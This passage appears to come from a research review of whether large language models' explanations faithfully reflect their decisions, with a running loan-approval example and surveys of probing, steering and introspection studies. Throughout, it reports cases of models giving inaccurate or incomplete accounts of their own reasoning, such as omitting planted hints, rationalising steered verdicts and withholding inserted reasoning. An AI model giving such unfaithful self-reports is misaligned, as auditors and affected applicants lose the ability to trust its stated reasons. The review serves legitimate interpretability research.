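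Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each pair had an original case and a similar one that differed in one or two features. For most subjects, the similar case came from real data. Five models, most of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

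Gains differed widely between subjects, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

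An explanation can be useful without containing anything that only the model could know. To test for such knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced predictive gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and the substitutes produced 28.0% to 33.2%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. By that standard, most of the predictive value comes from what any capable model would write about such a case.

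### Asking for the smallest change

B might instead ask the model what she would need to change in the case to get a different judgment. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked such answers against the models' behaviour and found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

A model can easily name a change that would reverse its verdict if the change can be any size. "If your income were ten times higher" would probably be true but useless. An earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), therefore also measured how close models came to the smallest change that works. It used three simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers had each model judge every possible combination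 of features, 1,920 for the income task, so they knew exactly where its verdict changed.

When the researchers asked seven models for any change that would reverse the income verdict, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest such change, only 36% of the suggestions worked. Across all three tasks, models found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. When OpenAI's o3 wasn't asked for the smallest change, its suggestions always worked, but it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when it had to push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million. When it was asked for the smallest change, only about 40% of its suggestions worked.

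Chance doesn't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the suggestions that had failed with the original wording failed with every rewording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models, which could nearly always identify which of four altered cases was closest to the original. In practice, B would probably get advice that goes too far or not far enough.

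Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models to edit film reviews and short logical inferences just enough to reverse their own verdict. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

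Both findings can be right. Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as one billion parameters, while the smallest in the earlier study had 27 billion, so size may matter mainly among smaller models. The tasks also differ. Replacing "terrible" with "great" reverses most verdicts on a film review, but no edit is as obvious for someone whose age and education put them near the point where the model's answer changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained, but did not look for the smallest edit that would have changed the answer.

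When the model was asked to identify the key evidence before editing it, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful.

### What can go wrong with the edits

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this kind don't suit LLMs. They say the tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified: models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar, and each part of an input contributes independently.

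A model can easily infer a fact that has been removed from a case. If an application lists both salary and monthly take-home pay, removing the salary may change nothing, because the model can work it out from the other figure. The test would then suggest that income didn't matter, even if it did. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several of them at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may fill a gap from general knowledge or refuse to answer a question that looks odd.

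An edit can also create an unusual or inconsistent combination of features. Arcuschin and colleagues used an LLM to discard edits that changed more than the intended concept, but their applicants still included a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied Matton's method to breast cancer records, it produced patients whose details were medically inconsistent. Using real records avoids this, but two features may then differ at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

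Herrewijnen and colleagues also raise chance variation and sensitivity to trivial changes in wording, which are easier to deal with. Testers can repeat the test and include a control, such as a reworded application with the same facts. If rewording moves A's share by 5 points and the income edit moves it by 27, income clearly matters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also estimated how much chance variation limits prediction. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, and even someone who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 77.8%. Chance variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

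Asking for reasons may alter the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that requests for explanations affect models' accuracy, and conclude that testers can't cleanly separate the decision from the explanation. A lender can measure this effect by running the same pair with and without the request. If A wins 75% of the time with it and 55% without, the rationale applies only to decisions made with the request. This is fine for a lender who always asks for reasons and tests the model with the same prompt, but not for an auditor who asks afterwards about decisions that the model made without giving any.

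Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections therefore count heavily against tests that use single runs and crude deletions, but much less against repeated tests with realistic edits and a control. The researchers also concede that if a verdict stays the same after the feature cited in the explanation is removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

### Omissions and false statements

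Suppose income contributed more than repayment history to the model's choice in the loan example, but the model writes only, "A has always repaid on time." That explanation is true but incomplete, and it would be false if it said that repayment history mattered most. Tests that check whether an explanation mentions a hint count leaving it out as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful.

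Zaman and Srivastava repeated the planted-hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint. They then sampled each explanation many times. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's opinion is incompleteness.

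That conclusion is generous, because it relies on 16 explanations and an applicant receives only one. If Gemma were equally likely to mention the information for every question, a rate of about 13% per attempt would be enough to produce a mention in 90% of sets of 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. The result does show that Gemma can produce the missing information, so a lender might obtain it by asking several times.

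Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. In many set-ups, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases where the reasoning had omitted the hint, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer. But reasoning can contribute to an answer and still misstate why the model gave it. A model that leans towards B because of her address might write that low debt is crucial, and that sentence might then lead it to choose B. Deleting the sentence would change the verdict, even though the sentence leaves out the influence of the address.

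How serious an omission is depends on what the reader is entitled to assume. A doctor who asks for arguments in favour of a diagnosis doesn't expect a complete list of influences. But when a refusal letter must give the principal reasons, the reader can assume that no more important reason is missing. Leaving out such a reason, such as income, would make the letter inaccurate even if every sentence in it were true.

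### Why the results seem to conflict

In Zaman and Srivastava's tests with planted hints, most explanations looked unfaithful, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues found explanations helpful for every model they tested. Both results can be true because explanations can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit a particular influence. For example, a model might decide mostly on income, repayment history and debt but slightly favour one district. If its rationales rank the three criteria correctly but never mention the district, they will help an observer predict most of its decisions, but a test that varies only the district will reveal the missing influence.

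Conversely, a model can evidently get much better at reporting a hint's influence while its reasoning becomes hardly more informative about its other answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would let another model predict their answers to altered questions. When the alteration was a planted hint, a score that combines detecting real influence with avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. For more general alterations, such as asking the same question about something else, the predictor's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The general questions were deliberately hard to predict, which may explain part of the difference.

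Hase and Potts trained the models on hints in favour of an answer, and the improvement didn't carry over to hints against one. A lender whose model had learned to disclose a manager's recommendation would still need to test whether it disclosed a manager's warning.

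## Whether models have knowledge of their own decision process

Suppose a lender's model lists income as the most important factor in its decisions, and the weights fitted to its choices also rank income first. The model's explanation may still be a guess based on what matters to most lenders, like the guesses of the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's test. An auditor can't rely on such guesses, since they will be wrong whenever the model departs from what most lenders do.

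When a model's report of its decision process and an outsider's guess are both right, comparing them shows little about whether the model knows its own process, because the model may have known what the outsider only guessed. A clearer test is to give the model preferences that no outsider could guess.

### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. A character's two options always differed on the same five criteria, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew a weight for each criterion at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

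A weighted sum with random weights determined which option each character would choose. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 of these choices per character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The weights fitted to these new choices correlated with the original weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely adopted the characters' preferences.

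Next, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing as each character, but to state only how heavily they were weighting each criterion. They made each request in a new conversation, so the models couldn't see their earlier choices. The table gives the correlations between stated and fitted weights.

| Whose statements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
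| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights not instilled by training, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights not instilled by training, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the original models act as the outsiders. If the trained models had kept some of their ordinary preferences, the original models could have used common sense to get some answers right, but they did hardly better than chance. The trained models therefore had information about their weights that neither the prompt nor general knowledge could supply.

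That information was incomplete, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the fitted weights account for about 29% of the variation in the stated ones. Some of the shortfall may come from error in the fitted weights, because 50 choices is a small sample for estimating five weights.

To improve the reports, the researchers trained the models again, this time on the correct weights for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This produced the correlations of 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one group of people choosing homes. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have worked out one character's weights from another's. They may have learned how to use the scale, for example by giving a strong dislike a large negative number, which would help them report knowledge they already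 had.

A lender would care most about the last two rows, which cover preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled in the models. The models made new kinds of decisions for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on the first 100 characters made the models' reports about these decisions much more accurate. However, these preferences weren't set by random weights, so an outsider might also guess what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal. Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare the models' reports with such guesses.

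No one seems to have published a replication on 2026 models. Training a lender's model this way would also require correct answers to train on. Plunkett and colleagues had these because they chose the weights themselves. *WaXup* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to describe themselves, notes that such data are still limited for models in real use. A lender could instead use weights estimated by regression, but the model would then learn to repeat any errors in those estimates.

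### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, that is, examined their own processing. Training on Macbeth's choices may simply have made the models describe his tastes correctly as a side effect. Similarly, someone who has learned a friend's habits can shop for her and describe what she likes without observing his own thinking as he shops.

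A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) supports this possibility. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with particular randomly chosen words. Afterwards, the model could predict its own first or second word when asked, although its training had included no such questions. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to treat the answers to a prompt as answers to questions about that prompt, too.

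For a lender, the difference matters most in unusual cases. A model with stored knowledge of its own habits could correctly report that it usually favours income. But if a manager's email swayed one decision, a model relying on that knowledge would still report "income" and be wrong about that decision. Plunkett and colleagues compared weights across many choices, so their results can't show whether the models would have noticed an influence on a single decision.

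*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model's report about itself must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal. Second, the model must represent something about its own processing, rather than just use that processing to answer. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold could be highly accurate and still fail the second condition.

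Singh and colleagues found that one well-known type of experiment fails even the first. In these experiments, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label more. Llama 3.1 8B did well at this, but simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. Plunkett and colleagues' study is much better protected against this problem, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, though they repeat the caveat about stored knowledge.

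A rationale can be faithful without meeting the second condition, regardless of how the model got its information. But researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the report and the decision share a cause.

### Reading and altering internal activity

As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can record this internal activity and train a probe, a small program that uses the numbers to predict something, such as which applicant the model will choose. The simplest probes are weighted sums, like the regressions in policy capturing, but their inputs are the model's internal numbers instead of ratings.

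A successful probe shows that a model's internal activity contains a piece of information, but not that the model used it. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats probing as a way to locate information rather than to establish causes. If an application includes an address, for example, a probe may well be able to read the address from the model's internal activity even when the address has no effect on the model's decision.

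*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that, across 64 models acting as judges, probes could recover information about which answer people preferred even when the judge's own verdict was wrong. The paper leaves open whether the judges used that information. The probes' advantage largely disappeared on tasks with a rubric, which are the closest to structured decisions.

Researchers test whether a model's internal activity causes its output by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activity while the model is running, and they add a random pattern of the same size as a control. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered seven LLM judges along patterns associated with biased scoring. Steering in one direction reproduced the bias on inputs that didn't normally trigger it, and steering in the opposite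 direction restored normal scores on inputs that did. Random patterns had roughly a tenth of the effect.

Experiments on a model's internal activity can distinguish between explanations of its choices that fit its behaviour equally well. For example, two models could make the same choice for every possible pair of applicants, even though one adds up the criteria and the other matches the applicants to remembered cases. Editing the applications couldn't tell these models apart, but examining their internal activity might. Researchers can also check that activity for signs of a verdict before the model starts writing its rationale.

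### Sums and symptoms

The clearest example of a model's account not matching its computation involves a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others. This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they could test by suppressing some features and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

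When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got this answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the reply also describes carrying and adding the tens, while the trace shows that the model made a rough estimate instead. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through a separate process that nobody designed. A model could also learn to explain loan decisions separately from how it learns to make them.

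A medical example from the same paper turned out differently. The model had to name one further symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia.

The tracing showed that features for preeclampsia were active before the model mentioned it. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct problems, which it had also considered. So the diagnosis the model gave as its reason did influence its answer. The tracing also ranks these factors by influence, much as fitted weights do, but for a single case.

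Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Even the traces of those successes capture only a small part of what the model did. In a harder case about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a sensible justification. The researchers couldn't tell from the trace whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses as its justification implied.

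### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examines which parts of its own activity a model can report. For each token in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the pattern of activity that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. At any point in a text, they can then list the words the model is most disposed to say, including ones it never writes.

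These unspoken words help determine answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" on its internal list, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps redirected the answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

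The patterns make up only a small part of the activity, but reports depend heavily on them. In one experiment, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each item into a reportable part, which held about 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the reportable part for another item's moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

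What the model reports can also differ from what guides its behaviour. In another experiment, it read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

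A criterion could work in the same way. If a model's preference for certain addresses comes from processing that it can't report, its answer to a question about addresses might have little to do with that preference. If the model weighs addresses in processing that it can report, its answer is more likely to be accurate. The study didn't test anything like a loan decision with several criteria, and its method works best for concepts that fit in one token, which might include "income" but not "income counts three times as much as repayment history".

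Gurnee and colleagues also inserted the pattern for a word, such as "lightning", while the model read a message saying that someone might have planted a thought. In most trials, the model reported the right word. This shows that what the model reports can depend on its internal activity, though it may not show that the model detected the tampering. Singh and colleagues had run a related test on four other models and added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. In those trials too, the models often said that someone had altered their activity, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

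### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or put mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. Answers depended more on the trace for some models and tasks than for others, and larger models sometimes gave the same answer regardless of the reasoning. Researchers have since tested whether the verdict can be found inside the model before it writes a trace.

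Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activity of five small models at the last token before the reasoning began. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The table shows how often the probe could tell a case the model would answer "yes" from one it would answer "no", where guessing would score 50%.

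| Task | Probe's success across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 98.8–100% |
| Judging social behaviour | 99.3–99.8% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 80.8–96.1% |
| Logical deduction | 68.8–87.8% |

Prediction alone is weak evidence of an early decision. Freedman and Toni's regression also predicted most choices from the ratings alone, and nobody would say that the ratings had made the decision. But Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the pattern that the probe had found, and this reversed the answers often, and more often than steering along random patterns. In a further test on a reasoning model, however, both kinds of steering changed few answers.

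Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But substituting reasoning that argued for the wrong answer made every model change more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A model's early leaning can therefore determine its answer when the reasoning agrees with it, but contrary reasoning can still override it.

Writing out the reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared how well a probe and another LLM reading the trace so far could predict the final answer at each point. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could identify the answer almost from the start, well before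 the LLM could. On graduate-level science questions, both started with much lower accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was using the reasoning to reach its answer. The pattern was less clear for GPT-OSS.

A probe applied partway through a reasoning trace may detect something other than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the model just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but another identified its final answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance. The problem isn't universal, since with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate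 mentioned. It is also less relevant to Cox and colleagues' probes, which they applied before the reasoning began.

Decisions about what to do can form early too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool, such as an outside program. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning began. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often justified the new decision.

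Cox and colleagues saw the same thing when they steered a model towards the wrong answer to a question about sport. The model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its conclusion. In other cases, the models stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that those facts didn't support. A lender's reviewer could catch both kinds of error. A trace that reached the steered verdict through true and relevant facts would be much harder to spot.

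Even when a trace determines the answer, the model's later explanation may not mention it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into a model's trace that led it to leave an expected item out of its answer. The study then asked the model why the item was missing and recorded whether it disclosed the inserted reasoning, made up another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the models generally didn't disclose it. A lender who asks for an explanation in a later message may therefore get a less accurate one than the original trace contains.

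### True reasons for an early verdict

A rationale can be accurate even if the model gives it after the verdict. In both of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model answered before it explained. Its explanation of how it computed the sum was largely wrong, but its explanation of its answer about the pregnant patient named a diagnosis that had influenced that answer.

Likewise, in the loan example, if A's higher income determines the choice while the model is still reading the applications, "A has the higher income" is a correct explanation, even though writing it did not affect the choice.

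If a model's choice is already fixed when it writes that it will compare the applicants before deciding, its trace misdescribes how it made the decision. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. But they also found that moments of apparent reconsideration occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted considerably, so a model that writes "wait" is often genuinely uncertain. A refusal letter gives reasons for the decision without describing the order of events, so those reasons can be accurate even if the whole trace was performative.

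To check the reasons, researchers would have to find the model's internal representation of income, weaken it, and see whether A's lead shrinks as the rationale implies. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar design for judgments about people's behaviour. It trains a separate probe for each dimension of the judgment, tests each probe on new kinds of situation, and then alters the model's internal activity to see whether the judgment changes as psychological theory predicts. For a lender, the prediction would come from the weights given in the model's explanation instead.
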